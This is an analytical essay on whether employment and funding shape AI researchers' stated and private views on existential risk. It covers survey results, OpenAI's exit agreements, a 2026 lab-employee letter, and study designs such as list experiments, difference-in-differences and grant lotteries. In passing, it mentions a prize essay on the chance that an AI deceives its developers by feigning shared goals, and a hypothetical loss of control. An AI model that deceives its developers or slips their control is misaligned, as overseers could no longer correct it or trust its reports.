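*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers some evidence on whether learning about AI safety changes experts' views. In its survey, 15% of experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. As with the survey's other results on familiarity, experts who were already worried may have been more likely to learn the term.

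Severin Field also ran an experiment within the survey to test whether arguments alone change minds. Respondents rated the nine statements about AI, spent up to five minutes on a randomly assigned reading, and then rated the statements again. Three of the readings were an excerpt by Stuart Russell about the difficulty of aligning AI; Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about technology in general; and a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing the malicious use of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction and served as a baseline.

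Respondents became very slightly more worried after reading, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four readings had similar effects. Field suggests that the experts had coherent worldviews that were hard to shift. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest change. Only 87 of the 111 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly divided. The effect on the debaters was a quarter of a standard deviation. An effect of that size would be about 0.3 points on Field's five-point scale for whether catastrophic risks are overstated, and could easily go undetected with groups of 22. Respondents answered the same questions twice within minutes, and some may have repeated their first answers to seem consistent.

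The result is still evidence against the idea that a single good argument converts experts. If learning explains why safety researchers are more worried than others, it must usually take longer than five minutes. Months of reading, or watching a model misbehave in a test, might have a much larger effect. So might months of self-interest, though learning and self-interest should produce different patterns.

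| | If the employer's interests changed the view | If new evidence changed the view |
|---|---|---|
| Which opinions change | Mainly those that matter to the employer | All those the evidence bears on |
| When they change | As early as the job offer | After the researcher sees the evidence |
| Accuracy of predictions | No better, or worse | Better |
| Outsiders who later see the same evidence | Mostly keep their views | Change their views in the same direction |

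Suppose a lab's private tests show its models improving much faster than outsiders think. This is good news for the company's profits, but it also makes people more likely to lose control of AI. A researcher who responded to the evidence would probably raise their estimates of both the profits and the risk. One who became more optimistic about the company's prospects, but no more worried about its models, would look more like someone protecting an interest. This comparison is less useful when the evidence and the employer's interests support the same belief. A lab researcher who comes to trust the company's safeguards, but not a competitor's, may be loyal or may simply have seen more of the company's safeguards.

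The timing of a change in a researcher's view could help to show whether the employer's interests or access to its unreleased models caused it. The debaters' beliefs changed within 15 minutes of learning their side, so an employer's interests could begin to affect a researcher as soon as they accept an offer. If the researcher's view changes after that but before they start work, access to unreleased models cannot be the reason. A later change is harder to interpret, because by then the researcher has also spent time with new colleagues.

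Researchers can pick up their colleagues' assumptions even on questions in which their employer has no stake, and from a distance this may look like learning. The accuracy of their predictions should help distinguish the two. On the questions that Schwardmann and colleagues asked, the competitions' adjudicators, who did not have to argue for either side, gave answers with a 69% chance of winning the prize for accuracy, compared with about 65% for the debaters. The adjudicators' greater experience may explain part of this difference, but it is what one would expect if arguing a side made people less accurate. A lab researcher who had learned something real should become better at predicting, for instance, which tests next year's models will pass. Success would make their account of the technology more credible, but it would be much weaker support for their estimate of the chance of extinction.

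## When the job changes what researchers say but not what they believe

Dana, the imaginary researcher in the previous section, could also join the lab, still believe that the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and tell a journalist it is 10%. The job would then have influenced her speech but not her belief. If she gave the same answer in a survey, it would look no different from the answer of a colleague who had really become less worried. Suppose 100 lab researchers and 100 academics all believe the chance is 20%. If half the lab researchers say 10% and everyone else says 20%, the lab's average answer is 15%, five points below the academics' average, even though the two groups hold the same belief.

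### From contracts to ridicule

Some contracts forbid researchers to criticise an employer or reveal what they saw there. Researchers with no such contract may still worry about a promotion, their next job or the value of their shares. Companies also review what their staff publish, and sometimes what they say in interviews. One safety researcher at Google DeepMind said in an online discussion that company communications departments often demand the right to edit podcasts, and that an employee who caused a scandal would probably lose permission to give interviews. The researcher advised people to assume that anyone addressing a large audience, especially on behalf of a large company, is not fully speaking their mind. The researcher still felt able to say a fair amount publicly about the dangers being real.

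People can also remain afraid to speak when there is no specific threat. In the same discussion, a former OpenAI employee recalled being scared to say things that might get them fired, even when they hardly cared whether they stayed. Often they could not point to anything concrete that justified the fear. Removing a clause from a contract would have done little to help someone in that position.

Outside the companies, a grantee may fear losing the next grant, and an academic may fear the ridicule that one of Field and colleagues' interviewees described. Grantees would then sound more worried than they are and academics less worried, which would widen the gap between their stated views.

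### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it, according to the passage Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who broke it or refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

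Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, called the provision allowing it to do so embarrassing, and denied having known about it. Piper then reported on company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Quartz reports that the company also promised to drop the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It would release former staff from existing clauses, except where OpenAI had promised not to disparage them in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes those released as a majority of past employees, so the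 clauses may still have applied to some.

That July, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from speaking out about the technology's risks, ABC News reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. In a 1 August letter to Altman, US senator Chuck Grassley (2024) raised the concern that the agreements might be keeping staff from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

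The agreement could have had an effect even if nobody lost any equity, because people may keep quiet to avoid the risk. Suppose ten researchers leave a lab, six of them critical of it and four content. If five of the critics sign and stay silent while the four content researchers praise the company, the public hears from one critic and four supporters. Critics then make up 20% of the former staff who speak, though they were 60% of those who left. The agreement did not silence everyone, as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign showed.

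The agreement restricted criticism of OpenAI, but a former employee could keep to it and still say that AI in general might cause human extinction. It would therefore have distorted what former employees said about OpenAI's safety practices much more than what they said about AI risk.

Staff at AI companies now have more legal protection. The Information reports that the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on AI safety, both require whistleblower protections at AI firms. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws with such protections, which they argue could expose trade secrets. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, has campaigned for companies to publish their internal policies on raising concerns. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* found that five of the six companies it examined had not published theirs when the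 campaign began.

### Silence in meetings

Staff may also hide their concerns from colleagues. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% fear of losing equity.

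The 82% is a poor guide to how many researchers hide worries about catastrophe. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who once said nothing about an exaggerated product demonstration counts the same as someone who hides a fear of extinction. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than researchers at frontier labs. There is no complete list of AI workers from which to draw a random sample, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer questions about silence. Workers in other industries keep quiet in meetings too, so the figure would be easier to interpret alongside a similar one for, say, engineers at car companies.

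AIWI has designed a narrower survey on barriers to speaking up, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents may skip any question, including which company they work for. To keep out impostors without identifying anyone, AIWI added trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer. The strict anonymity should encourage honest answers, but makes it hard to check who gave them.

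### What lab staff say in public and to reporters

Being paid by an AI lab does not stop everyone from voicing concern. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing it. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

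The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the signatures that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The table counts the anonymous signers in that copy. The table's last column comes from a slightly later tally by Andrew Trask, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn and did not include Meta.

| Employer | Signers | Anonymous signers | Anonymous share | Signers as a share of staff |
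|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | – |

Google's signers were about twice as likely as OpenAI's to withhold their names. That gap is roughly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Google employees may have had more to fear from signing openly, or Google may have stricter habits about public statements. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly complained on the day of the letter that rival labs' talk was full of doom, but Meta's signers were no more likely than OpenAI's to stay anonymous. However, 62 people is a small group, and Meta employees who feared Zuckerberg's reaction may not have signed at all.

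A signature is also weak evidence of how worried the signer is. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague, and thezvi argues that the vagueness was deliberate and helped attract signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". The wording left room for wide disagreement. In comments on akrolsmir's copy, one Anthropic employee did not consider the current pace of AI development dangerous yet, while another called building smarter-than-human AI without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal".

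Signing was also fairly safe at some companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. With Amodei's name near the top, a junior Anthropic employee could have signed to please a manager. In that case the job would also have influenced what the employee said, but toward alarm, which could explain part of Anthropic's high share of signers. Critics repeated the charge that such warnings serve to shut out competitors, though The Next Web calls that motive unproven. About 96% of the staff in Trask's tally did not sign. They may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the letter.

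Some lab employees have gone further when speaking to a reporter. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

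The letter contains no such criticism of executives, which fits the idea that staff say more when a reporter keeps them anonymous. But Mills's article appeared in November, four months after the letter. Researchers had seen more powerful models by then, so some may have become more worried. People who talk to reporters are also unlikely to be typical of their colleagues, and "many employees" was the sources' impression. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

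Similar accounts go back several years. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a report commissioned by the US government, whose co-author said that the concern among lab workers was hard to overstate. These accounts are good evidence that some lab staff are more worried than their employers' public statements suggest, but we can't tell from them what share of staff that is.

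### Pressure on grantees

A grantee who depends on a safety funder has a similar reason to be cautious, and possibly fewer alternatives. An engineer who offends one lab can apply to another, but a few grantmakers control much of the philanthropic money for AI safety.

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk at British universities, published a critique of the field's dominant approach. Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them that criticising leading figures in effective altruism could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added that the two of them did not know whether the fear was justified. The account is evidence that researchers feared a funder's reaction, which could be enough to keep some of them quiet, but not that any funder punished them. Their paper criticised how the field studied risk and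 who made its decisions, so a researcher who concluded that AI was not very dangerous might meet a different reaction.

Open Philanthropy has rewarded some doubts of that kind. In 2023 it held a contest for essays that might change its thinking about AI, and one prize went to an essay arguing that an AI would, by default, have less than a 1% chance of deceiving its developers by pretending to share their goals. This counts against the idea that the funder wanted to hear only alarming views. But a prize for one essay is a much smaller commitment than years of salary, and someone whose rent depends on a grant renewal may not find it very reassuring.

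Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought effective altruist funding might have influenced how AI Impacts framed its survey questions about existential risk. These researchers were outsiders who did not see how AI Impacts chose its wording.

Claims of lost support are hard to check. Funders reject many proposals, and an applicant who has criticised the funder can seldom tell whether the criticism or a weak proposal led to a rejection. The funder may not be sure either, if the reviewer found the applicant's opinions irritating. OpenAI's critics had firmer evidence, because they could point to a written clause.

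### Measuring the gap between speech and belief

The simplest test is to ask all of a lab's staff the same question, with a randomly chosen half answering under their names and the other half anonymously. If 12% of the named group and 22% of the anonymous group wanted the lab to stop training more powerful models, the ten-point difference would be due to people hiding their views when others could identify them. The true difference could be larger, because some employees will not trust a promise of anonymity, particularly in a small team where a job title is enough to identify someone.

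A *list experiment* gives more protection because respondents never answer the sensitive question directly. Suppose 1,000 lab employees take part. A random half see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I have changed teams this year", and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half do the same with those four statements plus "My employer should stop training more powerful models".

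| Number of statements agreed with | Four statements (500 people) | Five statements (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 28 |
| 1 | 135 | 107 |
| 2 | 185 | 170 |
| 3 | 115 | 135 |
| 4 | 25 | 52 |
| 5 | – | 8 |
| Average | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Chance decided who saw which list, so both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra agreement must then come from the fifth statement:

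share who agree = 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3, or 30%.

If only 12% of another 500 employees agreed when asked directly, with their names attached to their answers, about 18% of staff would be hiding their view.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. The standard error here is about 6.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the 30% runs from about 17% to 43%. With 50 people in each group, the margin would be about 41 points either way, too wide to be useful to a small safety team or nonprofit. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four. The eight people who agreed with all five revealed that they agree with the fifth, and a cautious person might report four instead. If all eight did so, the estimate would fall only to 28.4%, but it would fall further if more people agreed with everything. Careful designers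 therefore avoid combining harmless statements that the same people are likely to accept.

The sensitive statement has to suit the group. At a nonprofit that depends on safety funders, it might be "The chance that AI causes human extinction is below 1%". The test also needs a comparison group before anyone can attribute hidden views to the employer. If 18% of lab staff and 15% of academics hid a wish to stop training more powerful models, most of the silence at the lab might have nothing to do with working there.

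Another approach is to make misstatements costly by scoring forecasts for accuracy. One common rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose Dana believes there is a 30% chance that a lab will report a serious loss of control over one of its models next year. If Dana says 30%, the expected penalty is

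0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

If Dana says 10%, it rises to

0.3 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.25.

Honesty gives Dana the lowest expected penalty. But if each whole point costs $1,000, saying 10% costs Dana only $40 on average, which is trivial beside a large shareholding. Scoring therefore works best when employers can't see individual forecasts. It also requires that people live to check the outcome, so nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. Nor can it remove a sincere bias, as with the debaters who stayed biased when Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy. Because of this last limitation, scoring can help distinguish a job's effect on what researchers say from its effect on what they believe. If lab staff gave higher estimates of risk once they were paid for accuracy, they had probably been understating their beliefs. If their answers stayed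 the same even though the prize was large and the forecasts were private, any influence from the job was probably on their beliefs.

Personal choices can also reveal beliefs, since people have more at stake in them than in what they say. A researcher who publicly puts the risk at 2% but has stopped saving for retirement may privately be more worried. But someone who believes there is a 20% chance of catastrophe before they retire would still expect an 80% chance of needing a pension, so they might save almost as much as anyone else. Others may stop saving because they expect AI to make everyone rich. Savings would be more informative if researchers also explained them in a confidential interview, though this again relies on what people say.

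## Study designs that could separate selection from influence

To separate selection from influence, a study must estimate what researchers would have believed without the grant or job. The simplest estimate is each researcher's own view beforehand. A better one also uses the views of similar people whose jobs did not change, and the best uses the views of people who missed the grant or job by chance.

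### Before and after a move

Suppose a group of researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average before joining a frontier lab and at 15% two years later. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes the whole 5-point fall to the lab. Comparing people with themselves controls for traits that stay fixed, such as their training or temperament. But it also assumes that they would still have said 20% without the job, and two years of AI news could easily have changed their minds wherever they worked.

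*Difference-in-differences* deals with this by subtracting the change among similar people who did not move:

influence = (joiners' change) − (stayers' change).

Suppose that researchers who stayed outside the labs went from 12% to 16% over the same two years.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a lab | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Stayed outside | 12% | 16% | +4 points |
| Gap between them | +8 points | −1 point | −9 points |

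If the joiners had followed the stayers' trend, they would have risen from 20% to 24%. They ended at 15%, so the estimated influence of the lab is 15 − 24 = −9 points. The stayers ended at 16%, so selection accounts for 24 − 16 = +8 points. The lab attracted unusually worried people and made them much less worried, but a survey taken only at the end would show a gap of 1 point.

The calculation depends on the *parallel trends* assumption, which is that without the job, joiners' average view would have changed by as much as stayers' did. If Y₀ is again the view without the job, and Δ means the change between the two surveys,

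E[ΔY₀ | joined] = E[ΔY₀ | stayed].

The groups can start from different levels, as they do here, so ordinary self-selection doesn't bias the result if its effect stays constant. However, whether the assumption holds depends on the scale. The stayers' estimate rose by 4 points, which was also a rise of a third. If the joiners' estimate would have risen by a third too, it would have reached 26.7%, and the influence would be −11.7 points. Anyone planning such a study should choose the scale before seeing the answers.

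Nobody can test the parallel trends assumption directly, because it concerns how joiners' views would have changed had they not joined. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, show how its plausibility depends on why people join. If they could join for any reason, even future changes in their own views, the assumption is guaranteed to hold only if everyone's views would change by the same amount without the job. If they choose only on fixed traits, such as a lifelong love of engineering, the assumption requires only that those traits not predict how views would change without the job. Justifying difference-in-differences therefore requires an account of why researchers join labs.

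Difference-in-differences can produce badly wrong estimates. Ghanem and colleagues used it to reanalyse an American job-training scheme that had also been evaluated in a randomised experiment. The simple version's estimate differed from the experimental one by a large and statistically significant amount. Adjusting for participants' characteristics reduced the error.

### What can go wrong between two surveys

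A researcher's view may change before they move to an AI lab, and the change may cause the move. Suppose a researcher puts the risk from AI at 20% in a January survey, lowers that to 15% after reading a persuasive sceptical book in March, and then feels comfortable enough to join a lab. If they still answer 15% the following January, an analyst using difference-in-differences would attribute the drop to the lab, even though the book caused it.

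The hope of a job can also change views before the job starts. Jewish World Review quotes Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, who said that merely knowing technology companies are hiring can restrict research agendas and policy recommendations. If a student's estimate of AI risk falls from 20% to 17% while they prepare to apply, and to 15% after a year at the lab, a study that first surveys students when they apply would find the 2-point fall and miss the earlier 3-point fall. A change caused by reading a book and one caused by the hope of a job would look the same in the data, because both would happen before the start date. To tell them apart, a study needs a record of the person's views from well before they considered applying, and preferably of why those views changed.

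Extreme answers also tend to move back towards the average. If people join a lab after an unusually optimistic month, many will become more worried again wherever they work. In the example, the joiners started 8 points above the stayers. In a simple case that Ghanem and colleagues analyse, the error equals this starting gap multiplied by the share that would have closed anyway. If a quarter would have closed, the joiners would have fallen by 2 points relative to the stayers even without joining the lab, and the lab's actual influence would be −7 points rather than −9.

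*Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) argues that parallel trends are likely to fail whenever people's decisions depend on past values of the outcome being studied. *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?* (2022) reaches much the same conclusion from simulations, but describes an exception. If views follow a random walk, meaning that each change starts from the person's current view and nothing pulls them back, people's choices can depend on their past views without biasing a simple comparison.

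Matching each joiner with a stayer who gave the same first answer, an obvious remedy, can make the problem worse. Stayers average 12%, so a stayer who says 20% may just be more worried than usual that day, and might say 16% next time. The matched stayers would then seem to become less worried on their own, which would hide part of any reassuring effect of the lab. In the simulations, matching on earlier outcomes can break parallel trends even in the random-walk case, where the unmatched comparison works.

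Selective exit can also distort the comparison if worried joiners quit the lab and stop answering surveys. Researchers can address this by continuing to survey people after they leave and calculating changes only for individuals who answered both times. The comparison will still be distorted if the people who stopped answering had changed their minds differently from the rest.

A study would lose many more researchers if it inferred their views from published papers instead of surveys. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. After researchers moved permanently from universities to industry, they published 65% fewer papers a year and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all in a given year. Many would therefore drop out of the study soon after joining a lab,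 and those who kept publishing might be the ones whose conclusions the company was happy to release.

News that arrives between surveys cancels out if it affects joiners and stayers equally, but not if lab staff hear it sooner. Suppose a lab finishes a startling model in May, the second survey is in June, and the public sees the model in September. Staff views would seem to have drifted away from outsiders' views. Only a third survey, in October, could show whether the gap closed once outsiders had seen the same evidence.

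The stayers are not wholly free of lab influence either. Akcigit and colleagues found that a growing share of AI academics' income came from second jobs, and the records they used miss much consulting work. If labs also influence the professors who advise them, the comparison will understate the labs' effect on people's views. The two groups are also hard to separate because several academics now working at AI labs are only on leave from their universities, and a staff directory may still list them as professors.

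Finally, a researcher who told a newspaper that the risk was 20% may repeat the figure for years to avoid looking inconsistent, which would make any influence of funding seem smaller. Respondents may also try to reproduce their last survey answer. Organisers can test for this by asking a random half of the panel the risk question for the first time in the final survey. If that half's answers differ from the other half's, repetition has affected the results. Keeping earlier answers private should also help.

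### Several surveys, and people who leave

Two surveys give only one change per person, but several surveys before the move can show whether future joiners were already changing differently from everyone else. Suppose joiners went from 26% to 23% to 20% over the two years before the job, while stayers remained at 12%. A further fall to 17% in the first year at the lab would then look like a continuation of that trend. If joiners had instead stayed at 20% in all three surveys and then fallen to 15%, the job would be a much better explanation.

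Similar trends beforehand do not prove that the trends would have stayed similar without funding, because researchers can change their minds suddenly just before they apply. Surveys every three months would be more likely to catch such a change than annual ones.

An *event study* plots outcomes by time before and after a change. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) uses one to study how changing university affects professors' publications, citations and other outcomes. It compares 11,535 professors who moved with 208,168 who did not, lining up each year's movers with eligible non-movers over the same period. An analyst could use the same design to study views on AI risk if anyone had collected them every year. Only about 5% of the professors changed university during the study, so a panel of researchers needs to be large or to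 concentrate on people likely to move.

The choice of stayers also matters. Comparing joiners only with people who never join a lab uses information from the future to select the comparison group. Someone who still hasn't joined after five years has also gone five years without the change of mind that might lead them to apply. In the random-walk simulations, when past views affected who moved, parallel trends failed with this comparison group but held when joiners were compared with everyone who had not yet joined, including people who would join later.

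Researchers who leave labs provide another check. If working at a lab makes them less worried because of their interests or colleagues, some of the effect should wear off after they leave. Someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 20% to 15% at the lab might return to 18% after a year at a university. If selection explains everything, views should not change when people join or leave. A change that came from learning, such as seeing test results, should persist because people will still remember what they saw.

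However, leavers are a biased group, since growing worry is one reason for leaving. If a researcher's risk estimate rises from 15% to 30% in the months before resigning, the rise was not caused by the lab's influence ending. It would help to analyze separately those who left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a spouse's job in another city or the end of a fixed-term contract. Former staff may also keep their shares, in which case leaving changes their colleagues but not their financial interest.

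Changing jobs is disruptive in itself, which is a reason to compare people who join labs with people who change university in the same year. Akcigit and colleagues made a similar comparison of pay and found that researchers who went to industry gained 63% relative to similar people who switched jobs within academia.

### Grants and jobs that depend on chance

All the comparisons so far depend on an argument about why people moved. A study in which funding is assigned at random depends much less on that argument.

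Suppose a funder scores 300 applications and pays for the top 100. Reviewers thought the applicants ranked 100th and 101st nearly equal, but only the first gets a grant. Selection is unlikely to explain any difference in their views a year later, so comparing many such pairs estimates the grant's influence. Statisticians call this design a *regression discontinuity*. It assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that nobody can push a favoured applicant just over it. If the cut-off is a score of 70 and a grantmaker raises applicants from 69 to 70 because of their outlook, the funded and unfunded groups will differ in outlook before any money is paid.

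The result applies to borderline applicants. A researcher with several job offers may be much less sensitive to a funder's opinions than someone who barely won a first grant. Some rejected applicants will also find money elsewhere, which makes them more like the funded applicants and makes the grant's influence look smaller.

Funders can make the comparison cleaner by drawing lots. Suppose a safety funder receives 300 applications, rejects the 100 weakest and draws 100 winners from the other 200. A year later, the winners put the risk at 34% on average and the losers at 30%, which makes the influence of winning 4 points. If one in five losers obtained a similar grant elsewhere, winning raised the chance of having a grant by only 80 percentage points, so the influence of a grant is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points.

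A lottery also measures selection. If none of the losers had obtained money elsewhere, their average would show what grantees would have thought without a grant. If that average were 30% and comparable researchers who never applied averaged 12%, the 18-point difference would have come from who applied and whom the funder shortlisted. Losers have less reason than winners to answer the funder's emails, so an independent team should run the survey.

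Some funders already use lotteries, including New Zealand's Health Research Council, which has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. A safety funder could still exercise judgement by funding the best proposals outright and drawing lots only among the borderline ones.

Chance can also enter through the reviewer. If a funder assigns applications to grantmakers at random, some applicants will get a lenient one. Suppose the lenient grantmaker funds 50% of applications and the strict one 30%. A year later, everyone who drew the lenient grantmaker puts the risk at 31% on average, whether or not they were funded, and everyone who drew the strict one puts it at 30%. The difference in leniency gave grants to an extra 20% of applicants, so each of those grants changed the recipient's view by about

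(31 − 30) ÷ (0.50 − 0.30) = 5 points.

This requires that reviewers affect applicants' views only through the funding decision. A reviewer who sends sceptical comments may change an applicant's mind directly. The calculation also goes wrong if grantmakers differ in their tastes, not just in how strict they are, because the strict one may then fund people whom the lenient one would reject. This is a real risk in AI safety, where grantmakers may disagree about which research is useful at all. Funders are also likely to assign applications by topic, in which case the assignment isn't random and the method can't be used.

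Conference decisions offer something similar for jobs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes every submission with its referees' scores and the final decision. Which middling papers get in depends a good deal on luck. Accepted authors differed from rejected ones before the decision, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones and had written papers of similar quality. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two.

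Acceptance therefore led some researchers into industry for reasons that had little to do with their opinions about AI risk, but this effect is small. If acceptance sends an extra 5% of authors to these firms and a job there lowers a person's estimate by 9 points, the average among all accepted authors falls by 0.45 points. Even if all 18,000 answered a survey, half of them had been accepted, and their estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.37 points between accepted and rejected authors, so an effect of 0.45 would be hard to detect.

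The six firms are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so a move to OpenAI or Anthropic would not count. Among students, having a paper accepted led men to jobs at these firms but women to tenure-track university posts, so the estimate would mostly describe young men. Acceptance may also change someone's confidence or standing, which could affect their views even if they don't change jobs.

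### When the money suddenly stops

A funder's collapse can cut off researchers' grants for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The FTX Future Fund, which had AI safety as one of its main causes, began making grants in early 2022 with money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised.

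The natural comparison is between grantees who had already received their money and those who lost their grants while still waiting for payment. The fund had chosen both groups, so their initial views should be similar. If dependence on a safety funder keeps people alarmed, the grantees who lost their grants should have become less worried over the following year than those who had been paid. If selection explains grantees' views, the two groups should have continued to agree.

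Several factors complicate this test. Other funders replaced some of the lost money. Grantees who had already been paid did not have secure funding either, because the bankruptcy estate might demand the money back. The scandal also embarrassed the effective altruism movement, with which FTX's founder was closely associated, and may have made people in both groups trust its ideas less. Less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which changed many people's minds about AI. Its effect would cancel out if both groups reacted alike, but grantees who had moved to other work might have paid less attention.

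Losing a grant does not necessarily reverse the effect of receiving it. A researcher who spent a year on a safety grant has already made friends in the field and formed habits of thought, and losing the money does not remove them. Finding no change in views would therefore be weaker evidence against funding influence than the same finding from a grant lottery, whose losers never had the money. A study also can't go back and survey the grantees as they were in October 2022, so it would have to rely on what they had written in applications, papers and posts.

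Sudden rule changes could help measure influence on what researchers say publicly. When OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement clauses in May 2024, the release changed what they could say but not what they knew. An analyst could compare the change in how often they criticised the company after that month with the change in how often former staff of other labs criticised theirs. But the release followed a burst of press coverage that may also have encouraged people to speak, so a rise in criticism could not be attributed to the contracts alone.

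Most of these studies are possible in principle, but the records are in different hands.

| Design | Records needed besides people's views | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after and difference-in-differences | Dates of job changes | Researchers themselves, online career profiles, the US Census Bureau |
| Cut-off | Scores of all applicants, including rejected ones | Funders, fellowships and labs |
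| Lottery | Everyone entered in the draw, and the result | Funders |
| Lenient and strict reviewers | Who reviewed each application, and how it was assigned | Funders and some conferences |
| Funding collapse | Money promised and money received, with dates | The bankruptcy estate and the grantees |

Nearly every row in the table lacks a measure of researchers' views from before the funding decision. A funder could collect this cheaply by having an outside team survey all applicants on the day they apply and promise them that grantmakers will never see their answers.

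### Doctors, share analysts and economists

Researchers have used such comparisons to study doctors. Drug companies pay for many doctors' meals, travel and speeches, and doctors who receive payments prescribe more of the companies' drugs. But the companies may be picking doctors who already like their products, just as AI funders may pick researchers who already share their views. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) separated selection from influence using American records of payments from 2013 to 2015, linked to prescriptions under a public insurance scheme.

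Researchers tracked each doctor's prescribing of each drug before and after the doctor's first payment. Before the payment, paid doctors' prescribing followed the same trend as unpaid doctors'. In the months just after it, paid doctors' prescribing rose. This is good evidence of influence, since a doctor's fixed preference for a drug would not produce a rise at that moment.

Carey and colleagues also asked whether the doctors had learned something useful. For three major classes of drugs, doctors prescribed slightly less effective ones after being paid, though the difference was probably too small to matter to patients. When major drugs lost their patents, doctors paid by the makers switched patients to cheap generic versions as quickly as other doctors did. The payments seem to have influenced which drugs doctors thought of without making them favor the company in every decision.

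Prescriptions are easier to study than opinions, however. Pharmacies record them even if the doctor doesn't answer a survey, and a doctor can write hundreds in a month, while a researcher may give a public estimate of AI risk once in five years.

A study of share analysts shows that, without the timing, it can remain uncertain whether selection or influence explains a difference in views. Investment banks help companies sell shares to the public for the first time, and also employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) covers 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Over the year after a "buy" recommendation, shares recommended by analysts at the bank that had led the sale did 5.3% worse than those of companies of similar size, while shares recommended by analysts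 at other banks did 13.1% better.

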